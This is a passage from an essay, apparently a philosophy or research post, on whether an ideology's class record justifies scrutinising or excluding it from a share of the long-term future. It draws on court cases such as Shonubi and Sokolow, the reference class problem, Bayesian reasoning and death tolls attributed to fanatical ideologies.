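These objections mostly concern what a decision-maker owes to adherents. But a share of the future could give adherents power over people and animals who never agreed to it, including some who do not exist yet and cannot argue their case. Sir Richard Eggleston, who defended the rodeo organizers, thought it more unjust to refuse a remedy to a plaintiff who is probably right than to find against the spectator. Ross likewise warns that refusing to act on statistics can be a serious injustice to those who have been harmed. The potential victims of a value system would have far more to lose than the organizers, who stood to lose the price of a ticket.

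Several of the moral arguments also apply to these victims. If it is wrong to gamble at A's expense, it is also wrong to gamble at the expense of anyone who would live under A's rule. If excluding Clara disregards her ability to choose, a government of torturers would leave its victims with hardly any choices. Adams's own proposal applies to them too. It holds that people have a right to security, so anyone who puts their interests at risk must be disposed to guard against wronging them, and avoiding harm by luck is not enough. Adams compares this to friendship, since someone who helps only when it is convenient is not a real friend. A court that convicts on bare statistics violates this right, but a body might also violate it by giving a galaxy to a group whose class has a terrible record without guarding against the danger.

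Under moral encroachment, people need more evidence when a mistake would be worse, so they need a great deal to conclude either that a value system is dangerous or that it is safe. Bolinger accepts that standards of proof can be too high as well as too low, because a state that excludes too much evidence leaves its members unprotected. When both mistakes would be terrible, the account may rule out treating either answer as certain, and it gives no guidance on what to do in the meantime.

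Giving the unfairness objection a weight is one way to test it. If wrongful inclusion is 9 times worse than wrongful exclusion, the threshold for exclusion is 10 percent. Suppose that relying on a class record makes a wrongful exclusion twice as bad, because it adds an insult to the loss. The threshold then rises to 2/11, or about 18 percent, which could spare a few borderline systems from exclusion. If wrongful inclusion is 99 times worse, the same adjustment raises the threshold only from 1 percent to about 2 percent. To protect A, with its 90 percent record, the unfairness would have to make wrongful exclusion 81 times worse at the 9-to-1 ratio and 891 times worse at the 99-to-1 ratio.

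Someone who believes in strict rights will reject this arithmetic, just as most people would refuse to jail an innocent man to prevent a riot. But exclusion need not take away Clara's freedom or property, and probably nobody has a strict right to govern others. The rights argument is stronger if she wants only a small share that affects only consenting adults, and much weaker if she wants to raise children under B's laws.

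B's victims might still want conduct to count. Suppose B's adherents already rule a province and hold a thousand dissenters prisoner. If the rest of the world has announced that B will never get a share, the rulers gain nothing by releasing them. The dissenters would probably prefer a rule under which each release improved B's chances, even if they hoped B would fail.

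## The middle view: class records justify scrutiny, not exclusion

People who want conduct to count can still use class records to decide whose conduct to examine. On this middle view, a bad record among similar value systems sets the starting probability that a new one is dangerous, and is reason enough to investigate it. But nobody may exclude the system until the investigation has found evidence against that system in particular. Defenders of this view have to explain why the same probability can justify investigation but not exclusion, and what should happen if the investigation finds nothing.

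In *Belief, Credence, and Norms*, Buchak offers one explanation by distinguishing belief, which a person either has or lacks, from credence, which is a degree of confidence. If one company operates 80 percent of the blue buses, someone who knows nothing else can reasonably be 80 percent confident that its bus hit the victim. Buchak thinks that person should not believe it, though she could believe an eyewitness who is right only 75 percent of the time. Someone who believed a claim will think she was wrong if it turns out to be false, but someone who was only 80 percent confident in it need not think so. Buchak argues that our practice of holding people responsible depends on belief, and that credence cannot take its place.

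If so, someone could be 90 percent confident from the regional record that System A is dangerous without being entitled to believe it. That confidence is enough for deciding where to send inspectors. But it might also be enough for exclusion, if the purpose is to avoid a terrible risk and not to blame anyone. People buy fire insurance for a similar reason, without believing that their houses will burn down.

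### Grounds for a search

American police need less evidence to stop someone than a court needs to convict him. In *United States v. Sokolow* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld drug agents' stop of an airline passenger, which an appeals court had found unlawful. According to FindLaw's summary, the agents knew, among other things, that he had flown from Honolulu to Miami, a source city for illicit drugs, and stayed only 48 hours, although the round trip takes 20. He also seemed nervous, checked no luggage and had given a name that did not match his telephone listing. These facts alone would hardly be enough to convict anyone, since many innocent people take short trips to Miami and seem nervous.

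However, the facts were about this passenger's own journey. Bambauer explains in *Hassle* that police generally need individualized evidence even for a search, not just probabilistic inferences. So American law is stricter than the middle view, which would let a class record justify an investigation by itself. Bambauer argues that the requirement's only possible benefit is to reduce hassle, the chance that an innocent person will be searched or seized. If that is right, whether to investigate a value system on its class record depends mostly on how much the investigation would burden harmless systems.

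If one in five systems of some type is harmful, four in five investigations will burden people who pose no danger. The burden is very small if investigators only read published texts, but large if they plant informers in temples for twenty years. A hostile majority could easily use "scrutiny" as a cover for persecution. It might be fairer to examine every system whose adherents ask for a share, including the examiners' own. The class record would then affect only how closely the examiners look.

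### Some burglary and this burglary

Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2026), in *Profiling vs. Case-Specific Evidence*, give a probabilistic argument for treating profiles with suspicion. They define a profile as a set of stable characteristics, such as age or criminal history, with a plausible causal connection to some type of crime. Neither being in the prison yard nor walking down a sidewalk where everyone else is dealing drugs is a profile. System A's region may be no more informative than that sidewalk, while System B's command to torture dissenters is more like a criminal record.

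In their burglary example, 1 percent of the population has a prior conviction. Burglaries happen equally often in four settings, and the proportion of burglars with a prior conviction is different in each:

| Setting | Burglars with a prior conviction | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Wealthy area, daytime | 40% | 40 |
| Wealthy area, night | 70% | 70 |
| Low-income area, daytime | 90% | 90 |
| Low-income area, night | 95% | 95 |
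| All burglaries | about 74% | 74 |

The ratio of 74 applies to the hypothesis that the suspect committed some burglary at some time, but a trial is about a specific burglary. If that burglary happened in a wealthy area in the daytime, the ratio is only 40. Di Bello and colleagues consider the ratio effectively undefined if the setting is unknown, and they think a court should not use an average instead. They compare this to eyewitness testimony when the court doesn't know how far away the witness was or whether she was wearing her glasses. They conclude that a profile is not evidence that the defendant committed the crime charged.

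The example does not support such a strong conclusion. The ratio is at least 40 in every setting, so a court that doesn't know the setting still knows that the conviction counts heavily against the suspect. If other evidence has made his guilt 50 percent likely, a ratio of 74 raises this to 98.7 percent and a ratio of 40 to 97.6 percent. The conviction would be irrelevant only in a setting where burglars were no more likely than other people to have one, and the example has no such setting. The example does show that an average over many settings can be wrong by a factor of nearly two in one of them.

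A high ratio can also mislead people who forget how low the starting probability was. Suppose one of a town's 100,000 residents committed the burglary. About 1,000 residents have prior convictions, and there is a 74 percent chance that the burglar is one of them. So the chance that any particular resident with a conviction did it is about 1 in 1,350.

Di Bello and colleagues also discuss a real case, *United States v. Vue* (1994), in which two Hmong brothers in Minneapolis faced drug charges after someone sent a package of drugs to their address. According to law enforcement data, 95 percent of the city's smuggling cases involved people of Hmong ancestry, who were 6 percent of the population, a ratio of about 15. If the package alone made the brothers' guilt 50 percent likely, their ancestry would raise it to about 93 percent. Many people would find it disturbing that ancestry could matter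 so much. The 95 percent is also statistically doubtful, because it covers only cases that the police knew about. If they had searched Hmong families' mail more often than other people's, the figure would partly measure their own suspicion. Inspectors of value systems could make the same mistake by looking hardest at the types with the worst records, finding more problems there, and concluding that they had been right to look.

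The paper's account of case-specific evidence is more persuasive. On this account, all evidence relies on generalizations. A witness's report of a young man at the scene counts against a defendant who is a young man, and so, supposedly, do statistics showing that young men commit more burglaries. Both rely on the same common trait, but the witness's report concerns the time and place of this burglary and has a presumed causal link to it. Predictive evidence can also be specific in this way, such as a documented quarrel with the victim that gave the defendant a motive. Di Bello's *When Statistical Evidence Is not Specific Enough* had already tried to explain why statistics should cause concern in some court cases but not others.

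The demand for specificity gives value systems less protection than it gives defendants. Di Bello and colleagues expect less resistance to profiles when a decision is about general risk. In their example, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial may consider his age, employment and criminal history. They suggest profiles meet less resistance here partly because the judge is asking whether he will commit any offense at all. Whether System B would cause grave suffering is a similarly general question, so its class record is relevant.

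But a defendant who is denied bail still gets a trial, and the detention is supposed to end when the trial does. Pretrial practice therefore supports restricting a value system while people investigate it, but it offers much weaker support for excluding the system permanently.

### What an investigation could change

Bayes' rule shows how much an investigation could matter. Suppose 20 percent of the systems of some type have caused grave suffering, and System C, a new system of that type, is a candidate for a share. The starting odds that C is harmful are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. We update these odds on a finding by multiplying them by its likelihood ratio. The figures below are invented, and each row starts again from 20 percent.

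| Finding about C | Chance of it if C is harmful | Chance of it if C is harmless | New probability that C is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its texts demand punishment of dissenters | 0.6 | 0.05 | 75% |
| It has kept costly bargains | 0.3 | 0.9 | about 8% |
| It has kept costly bargains, but a harmful system would fake this | 0.85 | 0.9 | about 19% |

The texts are 12 times as likely if C is harmful as if it is not, so they raise the odds that C is harmful from 0.25 to 3, or from 20 to 75 percent. The record of keeping bargains is a third as likely if C is harmful, so on its own it lowers the odds from 0.25 to about 0.083. If investigators find both, and the two findings are independent, the odds are 1, or 50 percent, and the investigators are less certain whether C is harmful than when they started.

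The last row is a serious problem for the middle view. A good record is reassuring because a harmful system would not normally keep many bargains that require it to give something up. But if the reward for a good record is a galaxy, almost any bargain is worth keeping. Harmful systems will then keep theirs nearly as often as harmless ones, which makes a good record weaker evidence that a system is harmless.

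Investigating C is useful only if the result could change the decision. Suppose a wrongful exclusion counts as a loss of 1 and a wrongful inclusion as a loss of 9, so the threshold for exclusion is a 10 percent probability of harm. Excluding C on its class record has an expected loss of 0.8, because C is 80 percent likely to be harmless, and admitting it has an expected loss of 0.2 × 9, or 1.8. If people first check whether C has kept its bargains, and admit it only if it has, the expected loss falls to 0.62, with 0.54 from harmful systems that pass and 0.08 from harmless ones that fail. A probabilist would therefore also want to investigate, if doing so added a loss of less than 0.18.

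If harmful systems fake their records, the check is worthless, because C stays above the 10 percent threshold whether it passes or fails. If wrongful inclusion is 99 times worse than wrongful exclusion, even an honest record isn't enough, since 8 percent is well above the threshold of 1 percent. In those cases the probabilist would exclude C without investigating its bargains. Someone who holds the middle view as a principle would refuse to do this and would have to accept the extra risk.

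This disagreement is sharpest when an investigation finds no evidence either way. Suppose inspectors visit System A and find that its founders left no writings and its few adherents won't discuss politics. The probability of harm might stay near 90 percent. Most people would consider it reckless to admit A, but excluding it would mean deciding by the class record after all. The best answer may be to wait, especially if a long reflection is planned anyway. Distant galaxies would lose some of their value in the meantime, but A's adherents could still produce evidence, and nobody would have done anything irreversible. The delay could become permanent, however, so in fairness to A, the people who impose it would have to say what evidence would end it.

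### Smaller shares for riskier systems

Those who dislike both fully admitting System C and excluding it could reduce its share instead. The court in *Sindell* divided liability among drug companies by market share, and a body dividing the future could reduce each system's share by its probability of harm. System C would keep 80 percent of a full share on its class record alone, 25 percent if its texts demanded punishment of dissenters, and 92 percent if it had honestly kept its bargains.

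This would remove the arbitrary jump at the threshold, where a slight change in the evidence determines whether a system gets a galaxy or nothing. Even a suspected system would have something to trade, and its adherents would have some reason to improve even a very bad record.

But the comparison with *Sindell* is misleading. Every drug company had sold the drug, and over many lawsuits each would pay for roughly the harm it had caused. Suppose 100 value systems each have a 20 percent chance of being harmful, and 20 of them are. Taking a fifth of each system's share removes 20 full shares, which matches the number of harmful systems. But 16 of those shares come from harmless systems and only 4 from harmful ones. The harmful systems keep 16 of their 20 shares, and no later case corrects the mistake.

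The formula also has an odd effect on expected harm. If harm is proportional to the size of the share, the expected harm from a system is *p*(1 − *p*) times the harm it would do with a full share. This is greatest when *p* is 50 percent, and it is the same at 80 percent as at 20 percent. If the good a system does is also proportional to its share, a partial share can't be better in expectation than both a full share and no share. The system should get a full share if that would do more good than harm on average, and none otherwise.

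Partial shares make more sense if the first part of a share does most of the good and the last part does most of the harm. This might be true of a peaceful sect that wants one planet and could threaten its neighbors only by raising an army from a thousand planets. It would not be true of a group that could do something terrible with just one planet.

Giving a suspected system a share that others can take back might be safer. Its adherents could start with one province, under inspection, and receive more if they treated people well. This deals with irreversible harm better than a smaller permanent share does, but only while the others remain strong enough to take the province back. A harmful group would also have a strong reason to wait before doing harm, as in the last row of the table for System C.

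### One rule for every system

Another option is to let every value system have its share and forbid the worst uses of those shares. Some writers who blame fanatical ideologies for most of recent history's worst atrocities have proposed a universal ban on deliberately inflicting extreme, involuntary suffering on any sentient being. They suggest putting the ban in a founding charter for the institutions that govern space settlement, and think it might be the charter's most important provision.

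Under this rule, A's adherents could not complain that they were suffering for their neighbors' crimes, and people who follow B but ignore its command to torture dissenters would lose nothing. The rule would also apply to groups nobody had suspected, including the majority that wrote it. A court could try anyone accused of breaking it for a specific act, using ordinary evidence, so the puzzles about bare statistics would mostly not arise.

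The wording leaves gaps, though. A government that lets animals suffer terribly for cheap meat might claim that the suffering isn't deliberate, since it isn't inflicted for its own sake. People who grow up in B might sincerely consent to punishments that outsiders consider torture. The rule's proponents would also like to protect people of every moral outlook, including fanatics, from acts that those people find extremely bad, such as gratuitously burning holy books. They allow exceptions for very strong reasons, because otherwise a group that considered music an abomination could demand silence from everyone else.

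Enforcement is the larger problem. If the rule prevents a fraction *e* of the grave suffering that harmful systems would otherwise cause, a system's effective risk falls from *p* to *p*(1 − *e*). System C has a 20 percent risk, so enforcement would have to work half the time to reach the 10 percent threshold and 95 percent of the time to reach the 1 percent threshold. If C's texts demanded punishment of dissenters, the second figure would be almost 99 percent. No human legal system has come close to that in governing people who control their own territory, and a law that operates only after harm has occurred would not protect the first victims.

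Forethought thinks superintelligent AI could make iron-clad contracts possible, so perhaps adherents could bind themselves to the rule before leaving for a distant galaxy. But Forethought also doubts whether different groups would agree on a legal system that reliably prevented the most destructive threats, or whether such a system would be stable. An authority strong enough to enforce the rule everywhere would also be dangerous, because whoever controlled it could start forbidding other things.

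Inspectors would probably still use class records. They could not watch every settlement equally, and they would have good reason to visit B's more often than those of a sect with a peaceful history. B's harmless adherents might find the visits insulting, but they would keep their galaxy. The rule would offer little protection in a galaxy too distant to inspect, where someone like Clara could still build B's prisons in secret.

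## Which class a value system belongs to

Before inspectors can use a value system's class record, they have to decide which class to use. Every system belongs to many classes, and the proportion of systems that caused grave suffering can differ greatly from one class to another. This is the reference class problem, and it affects anyone who uses class records, whether to exclude value systems or only to decide which ones to inspect.

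The English logician John Venn described the reference class problem in 1876 with the example of a fifty-year-old Englishman who has consumption. Someone estimating the man's chance of living to sixty-one could look at people of fifty, at Englishmen or at consumptives, and would get a different figure from each. Using everything we know about him doesn't help, because nobody else fits the full description and so there are no statistics for it. Hans Reichenbach, the philosopher who named the problem, recommended the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Franklin (2010) agrees in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, provided that people narrow the class only by relevant traits.

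Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that all the main interpretations of probability have their own versions of the reference class problem, including the view that a probability is a person's degree of confidence. Many philosophers regard the problem as a difficulty only for those who define probability as a frequency. Devanesan (2023) makes a point similar to Hájek's about medicine in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*. A doctor may describe a patient's risk as her own degree of confidence, but she still has to decide which objective considerations should determine it.

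### Shonubi's seven other trips

Legal writers usually discuss the problem through the case of Charles Shonubi, a toll collector at the George Washington Bridge. On December 10, 1991, he arrived at New York's John F. Kennedy Airport from Lagos via Amsterdam. A customs inspector became suspicious and got his consent to an X-ray, and over the next two days Shonubi passed 103 balloons containing 427.4 grams of heroin. According to Judge Cardamone's 1993 opinion in *United States v. Shonubi*, he refused a plea bargain that might have meant 30 months in prison, and a jury convicted him.

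Federal sentencing guidelines based Shonubi's punishment on all the heroin he had smuggled, including on trips he hadn't been charged for. The trial judge found that he had made seven earlier trips since September 1990, but nobody knew how much he had carried on them. The judge multiplied the 427.4 grams found on Shonubi when he was caught by eight. This raised the sentencing range from 78–97 months to 151–188 months, and Shonubi got 151. The appeals court accepted the finding of eight trips but rejected the multiplication. It sent the case back and asked for "specific evidence" of the quantity, such as drug records, admissions or live testimony.

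The trial judge then held a long hearing, which Chief Judge Newman's 1997 opinion in *United States v. Shonubi* describes. The government produced records of 117 other Nigerians whom officers had caught at the same airport, during the same period, with heroin in their stomachs. Its expert had a computer pick seven of these couriers at random and add up their loads, and repeat this 100,000 times. One of the court's own experts distributed a pound of powdered sugar among 103 balloons, reflected on the task of swallowing them, and concluded that couriers learn to carry more with practice. The estimates differed widely:

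| Method | Heroin on all eight trips |
|---|---|
| Multiply the last trip by eight | 3,419 grams |
| Seven random couriers, plus the last trip | 75 percent chance of more than 3,140 grams |
| Steady learning, starting from the smallest load among the 117 | 1,930 grams |
| Slower learning from the same start | 1,479 grams |
| The judge's own estimate, counting all eight trips | 2,110 grams |
| The judge's own estimate, counting only trips at least 95 percent likely to have involved heroin | 752 grams |

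The guidelines had dividing lines at 1,000 and 3,000 grams, so these methods would have put Shonubi in three different brackets. The judge chose the middle one, added two levels for perjury at the trial, and again sentenced him to 151 months.

Franklin asks why the judge used Nigerian couriers as the reference class and not toll collectors at the George Washington Bridge. Mark Colyvan, Helen Regan and Scott Ferson expressed the general worry in the title of their 2001 article, *Is It a Crime to Belong to a Reference Class?* Franklin answers that a trait is relevant only if it correlates with the outcome, and nobody had reason to think that working as a toll collector did.

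But the 117 couriers were not an ideal class either. Officers had caught all of them, whereas Shonubi got through on his seven earlier trips. If officers are more likely to catch people with bigger loads, the 117 would tend to have carried more than couriers who get through. The government's calculation also treated seven trips by one man as if seven different people had made them. If Shonubi carried about the same amount each time, he would have needed about 388 grams per trip to reach the expert's total for the seven trips. Half of the 117 couriers carried less than 414.5 grams, so the chance that he reached that total would be only somewhat above one half, not 75 percent.

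Newman's court threw out the sentence a second time. Newman explained that specific evidence can be circumstantial, as a smuggler's own ledger would be, but it must point to a quantity that this defendant handled. The 117 records showed only what other people had done. The trial judge had objected that the 427.4 grams was also an estimate, because a chemist had weighed the heroin in just four balloons and multiplied the average by 103. Newman replied that Shonubi had never contested that figure, that it concerned the crime the jury had convicted him of, and that the balloons were his. The chemist had also picked the four balloons at random, which guards against bias, whereas the 117 couriers were not a random sample.

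Shonubi's final sentence was 97 months. In *United States v. Shonubi* (1997), the last of the five decisions, trial judge Weinstein called this result compassionate and just but thought the appeals court's reasoning was of "dubious validity". The Federal Rules of Evidence have no category of specific evidence, and he compared the new rule requiring it to the practice, dating back to the Middle Ages, of limiting evidence by type. The Second Circuit still applied the rule in *United States v. Pauling* (2019), requiring specific evidence of a drug quantity or evidence from which a jury could logically extrapolate one.

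The rule was partly a response to unusually harsh sentencing guidelines. Newman defended it by arguing that the guidelines punished uncharged conduct exactly as severely as a conviction would. Kotsoglou (2022), in *The Specific Evidence Rule*, argues that any such rule is a political choice which protects personal autonomy, and that statistics can neither support nor refute it. The court agreed that Shonubi had smuggled heroin on seven earlier trips, but under the rule it sentenced him as if he had carried none on them, an estimate that must be too low if the court was right about the trips.

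The judges also rejected the original multiplication, though it used only Shonubi's own conduct. So evidence about the right party can still not be specific enough. A value system's good behavior in one province would be evidence about that system, but inferring how it would behave across a galaxy is a bigger step than inferring from one flight to another.

### Three traits and three answers

Suppose that adherents of System D, another invented doctrine, ask for a share of the long-term future. The doctrine is retributive (it holds that wrongdoers deserve to suffer), has a single central leadership, and is committed to non-violence. Of the known retributive systems, 40 percent caused mass suffering, compared with 60 percent of centrally led systems and 5 percent of non-violent ones. The threshold for exclusion is 25 percent, which is right if wrongly including a system is three times as bad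 as wrongly excluding one.

D's opponents will call it retributive or centrally led and exclude it, while its supporters will call it non-violent and admit it. Both sides describe D truthfully and use accurate figures.

An agency could try to avoid the argument by giving each system a risk score and checking that the scores are right on average within each type. Hu (2024) argues in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* that this doesn't guarantee that the same score means the same thing for everyone, because each person also belongs to many other groups, for which the scores may not be right on average. Likewise, a score of 40 percent could be right on average for retributive systems but far too high for the few non-violent ones among them.

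Ideally, Franklin would use the class of systems that share all of D's relevant traits, but only three such systems are known. If none of them caused mass suffering, Laplace's rule of succession puts D's risk at 20 percent, and D gets its share. If one of them did, the risk is 40 percent, and D gets nothing. Three cases are very little evidence, because even if half of all such systems were dangerous, there would be a one-in-eight chance that all three were harmless.

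Franklin says the problem is unsolved when the narrow class is too small and the wider ones conflict. He borrows the example of Jones, a Texan philosopher in an imaginary world where 99 percent of Texans and 1 percent of philosophers are millionaires. Thorn (2017) shows in *On the preference for more specific reference classes* that one can often estimate the frequency in a narrow class from precise figures for a wider class that contains it. But D's three wide classes would give three different estimates for the same narrow class.

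We could also treat D's traits as separate pieces of evidence and multiply their likelihood ratios, as with the tire marks and the hubcap. The verdict on D then depends on how often value systems in general, the vaguest class of all, cause mass suffering. If the frequency is 20 percent, the three traits together give D a risk of about 46 percent. If it is 30 percent, the risk is about 22 percent. The risk falls because retribution and central leadership look less unusual when value systems in general have a worse record.

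The multiplication also assumes that the traits are independent among harmful systems and among harmless ones, which they probably aren't. A doctrine that is both retributive and non-violent may leave punishment to God, in which case the record of systems whose followers punished people themselves is hardly relevant. Central leadership could restrain followers of D who are inclined to violence, or it could let one leader abolish the commitment to non-violence overnight. Three similar cases are too few to determine statistically which of these is true, so someone would have to study how D works.

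### Choosing a class as statisticians choose a model

In *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, Cheng (2009) argues that courts can do better than debate which class seems natural. In his example, a woman gets cancer after a chemical spill and wants to show that the spill doubled her risk. She compares herself with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer, while the defendant points out that she smokes. A jury would reject an implausible class, such as women who own blue handbags and like sushi, but lawyers know this and propose only plausible ones. The jury's intuition can't settle which of those to use.

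Cheng compares choosing a class to fitting a curve through data, such as students' grades plotted against the hours they study. A straight line may miss a real pattern. A very wavy curve fits these students better but predicts new students' grades worse, because some of its waves follow chance variation. A class that is too narrow has the same fault. Statisticians have formulas that reward a model for fitting the data and penalize it for complexity, and a court could use one to compare the classes the two sides propose. Cheng admits that nobody knows how to find the best class, but a court only has to decide which of two is better.

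Franklin reports that Cheng recommends the Akaike information criterion or something similar. Each model scores 2*k* − 2 ln *L*, where *k* is the number of frequencies the model estimates and *L* is the probability of the actual record if those frequencies are right. Lower scores are better. Suppose one of 20 known non-violent systems caused mass suffering. D's supporters want to treat all 20 as one class, but its opponents want a separate class for the three that are also retributive and centrally led.

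| The one harmful system is | Score with one class of 20 | Score with a separate class of 3 | Frequency in the better class | Decision on D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one of the three | 9.9 | 7.8 | 1 in 3 | Exclude |
| one of the other 17 | 9.9 | 11.6 | 1 in 20 | Admit |

So the method gives a definite answer that neither side can change by arguing well, but the answer depends entirely on one historical case. The separate class would get the same winning score for any trait that the harmful system happened to share with just two others. An opponent who is free to search everything D teaches will probably find such a trait. To prevent this, both sides would have to commit to their classes before looking at the record, which is hard because the record is history they already know.

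Franklin considers Cheng's approach workable but not the only respectable one. Some statisticians don't care how complex a curve is as long as it is smooth. The methods tend to give similar curves when there is plenty of data, but D's record has at most 20 cases.

### Why value systems are harder than buses

Value systems can't be sorted and counted as easily as a town's buses. A bus is either blue or not, and two blue buses on the same street are plainly two buses, but value systems have no such clear boundaries between types or between one system and another.

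There are also very few value systems to learn from. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that making many predictions at once eases the problem, and that purely statistical tools can then keep it small, although they can't solve it for one individual. This applies to a bank with a million borrowers, but not to people deciding on a handful of value systems, perhaps once.

The few cases are not independent either. Many systems share a common ancestor, copied one another's institutions or fought in the same wars. Survey statisticians estimate that *n* cases with an average correlation of *r* are worth about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones when estimating a frequency. With a correlation of 0.3, 20 systems are worth about three. A class that seems large enough for reliable statistics may therefore give no better an estimate than the three systems that share all of D's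 traits.

Counting value systems is also difficult. Suppose the one harmful system among the 20 later split into seven sects, all of which continued to persecute people. If we count the sects as one system, the frequency is 1 in 20, or 5 percent. If we count them separately, it is 7 in 26, or 27 percent, which puts D above the threshold. Historians could defend either count. If the sects had instead disowned the persecution, counting them separately would lower the frequency, so D's supporters would favor a separate count.

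Value systems also last for very different lengths of time, and they change. Suppose that any system in power has a 1 percent chance of causing mass suffering in each decade. About 40 percent of the systems that ruled for five centuries will have done so, but only about 5 percent of those that ruled for fifty years. The long-lived systems look eight times as dangerous, even though the risk per decade is the same. A value system given a share of the long-term future could hold it for millions of years, so a low figure from short reigns may not mean that the long-term risk is low. If a system has become less dangerous over time, perhaps because a religion stopped burning heretics three hundred years ago, its full record overstates its current risk.

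Everyone who helps to divide up the future holds some value system and so has a stake in how value systems are classified, whereas a judge in a cancer case normally has no stake in whether the plaintiff belongs with smokers or with women under fifty. People tend to describe their own value system narrowly and their rivals' broadly. A liberal might object to sharing a class with every regime that ever claimed to act for the people, yet be happy to put all theocracies together. The classifiers may even disagree about what counts as mass suffering. If the suffering of farmed animals counts, most of the systems that have governed a modern country, including the classifiers' own, belong in the harmful class.

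One safeguard would be to exclude a system only if its risk exceeds the threshold in every class that either side can show to be relevant. This rule would protect D because D is committed to non-violence. But it might also protect a dangerous system if its supporters found one relevant class with a good record, and they would have a strong reason to look for one.

### Confidence in the model

These difficulties suggest another explanation of what is wrong with naked statistics. Steele and Colyvan (2023), in *Meta-uncertainty and the proof paradoxes*, think there is no quality that an eyewitness report has and a market share lacks, though most philosophers look for one. In the legal puzzles, the probability of guilt comes almost entirely from a single statistical model, and one can doubt the model as well as the outcome. Steele and Colyvan call doubt about the model "meta-uncertainty". All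 evidence is open to it to some extent, and naked statistics are especially open to it.

In the bus case, the model is that every bus in town was equally likely to hit the victim, but nobody has checked this. The Blue Bus Company might have safer drivers, or might not run on that road at night. The prison yard case fits less well, because the puzzle stipulates both the numbers and the random choice of defendant, which leaves little in the model to doubt. People are still reluctant to convict, perhaps because they don't accept the stipulation, since real prosecutors rarely choose defendants at random.

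The diagnosis fits the invented value systems well. System A's 90 percent comes from a single model in which only the region matters, and nobody has tested that assumption. System B's 90 percent is harder to challenge, because its class consists of systems that command torture. System D's figure is the most doubtful, since equally careful people could put it anywhere from 5 to 60 percent.

A probabilist may reply that doubts about the model are just more uncertainty, which we can average into *p*. If D's three wide classes deserve equal trust, its risk is 35 percent. If the non-violent class deserves three times as much trust as each of the others, the risk is 23 percent, and D gets its share. On this view, the decision-makers should treat D exactly like a system whose 23 percent risk comes from a thousand independent cases.

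They should not do so if they can wait. One discovery about D could change its estimated risk to 5 or 60 percent, whereas another case would hardly change the figure for the other system, so investigating D is much more worthwhile. If they have to decide at once, the probabilist's reply is stronger. Doubts about a model do not automatically favor the accused, because the true risk could be higher or lower than the estimate. Courts handle this by assigning a burden of proof, so the party who relies on a doubtful model loses. No one has settled who should bear that burden in decisions about who gets a galaxy.

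### Witnesses have reference classes too

The probabilist can also point out that evidence about a single case faces the reference class problem too. The rodeo steward's 70 percent may not hold at dusk, or with strangers, or when a man is climbing away from her. If D's leaders have released prisoners for thirty years, somebody has to decide whether to compare them with all rulers who release prisoners or only with those who do so hoping for a reward. If Hájek is right that every main interpretation of probability has some version of the problem, nobody can use the problem to reject class records while keeping all other evidence.

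But the problem is less serious for the steward's testimony than for D. Researchers can show her a hundred strangers at dusk and count her mistakes. If she is right between 60 and 80 percent of the time under every plausible description of the conditions, her testimony meets the civil standard whichever description the court chooses. D's figures fall on both sides of the threshold, and nobody can run a hundred trials of giving D power. Unless other evidence turns up, refusing to choose a class for D amounts to giving D its share as though its risk were below 25 percent, much as the appeals court counted Shonubi's seven earlier loads as zero.

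## What the record of fanatical ideologies shows

Some researchers who study risks to the long-term future worry about fanatical ideologies as a class. They argue that fanaticism was behind most deaths from mass violence since 1800, and that the usual reasons for giving everyone a say in humanity's future may not apply to fanatics. They don't discuss naked statistical evidence or demand that fanatics lose all influence, but nobody else seems to have come as close to using real data to argue for excluding value systems by type.

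### Certainty, hatred and violence

The researchers define fanatics by three traits. Fanatics are certain that they have found an infallible authority, such as a scripture, a leader or a party. They divide humanity into a righteous "us" and an evil "them". They will use any means to win, including mass killing. The researchers mostly have in mind totalitarian communism, fascist ethno-nationalism and religious fundamentalism.

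People can have some of these traits without the others. The researchers imagine a "Bayesian Nazi" who isn't certain of his views, so he might still change his mind. They also distinguish fanaticism from strong moral conviction. Martin Luther King Jr. held radical views for his time, but he was open to evidence, looked for allies across racial lines and rejected violence.

A religion or party can also enter or leave the class of fanatical ideologies. The researchers think the average Christian was much more fanatical during the Spanish Inquisition than today, and that China's Communist Party long ago replaced Mao's fanaticism with pragmatism. So the record of that class is evidence against particular movements at particular times, not against Christianity, Islam, communism or nationalism in general.

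People have often called their opponents fanatics. Katsafanas (2019) notes in *Fanaticism and Sacred Values* that abolitionists and defenders of slavery used the word for each other. Kant considered Taoists fanatics, and Nietzsche considered Kant one. A definition based on traits is better than name-calling because outsiders can check it, but it doesn't distinguish just causes from unjust ones. The abolitionist John Brown arguably had all three traits, since he was certain that God opposed slavery, regarded slaveholders as evil and killed people for the cause. A committee excluding fanatics from the future in 1859 might well have excluded him and kept the slaveholders.

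### Checking the death tolls

The researchers listed the ten deadliest intentional mass killings since 1800 and judged that fanaticism was a major driver of eight, meaning one of the handful of most important causes. They attribute the other two, King Leopold's rule in the Congo and the First World War, mainly to greed and to rivalry between great powers, respectively. Calling fanaticism a major driver is a weaker claim than saying the killing would not have happened without it, though they find the stronger claim plausible for some atrocities, including the Holocaust and Stalin's Great Purge.

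They also added up deaths by type of perpetrator:

| Deaths since 1800 | Millions | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| All 116 events with more than 100,000 deaths | 266 | 100% |
| The ten worst events | 181 | 68% of 266 |
| Events with more than 500,000 deaths | 253 | 95% of 266 |
| Deaths caused by fanatical actors | 174 | 69% of 253 |
| Deaths caused by non-fanatical actors | 40 | 16% of 253 |
| Deaths caused by totalitarian regimes | 153 | 60% of 253 |

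The researchers classified only the events with more than 500,000 deaths. The 174 million deaths they attributed to fanatics are 69 percent of the deaths in those events and 65 percent of the overall total of 266 million. The fanatical and non-fanatical deaths add up to 214 million, which leaves 39 million in neither category, presumably because the motives were mixed or unclear. Depending on how one classifies these deaths, fanatics were responsible for 69 to 84 percent of the deaths in the larger events.

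The rules for what to count matter more. The researchers left out famines they considered unintended, including about 30 million deaths in Mao's Great Leap Forward and 25 to 30 million in British India. They included the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s because they think Stalin deliberately made it worse. If we add 30 million deaths for each of these two omitted famines, the fanatical share falls to about 65 percent if we blame fanaticism for Mao's famine, and to about 56 percent if we blame it for neither.

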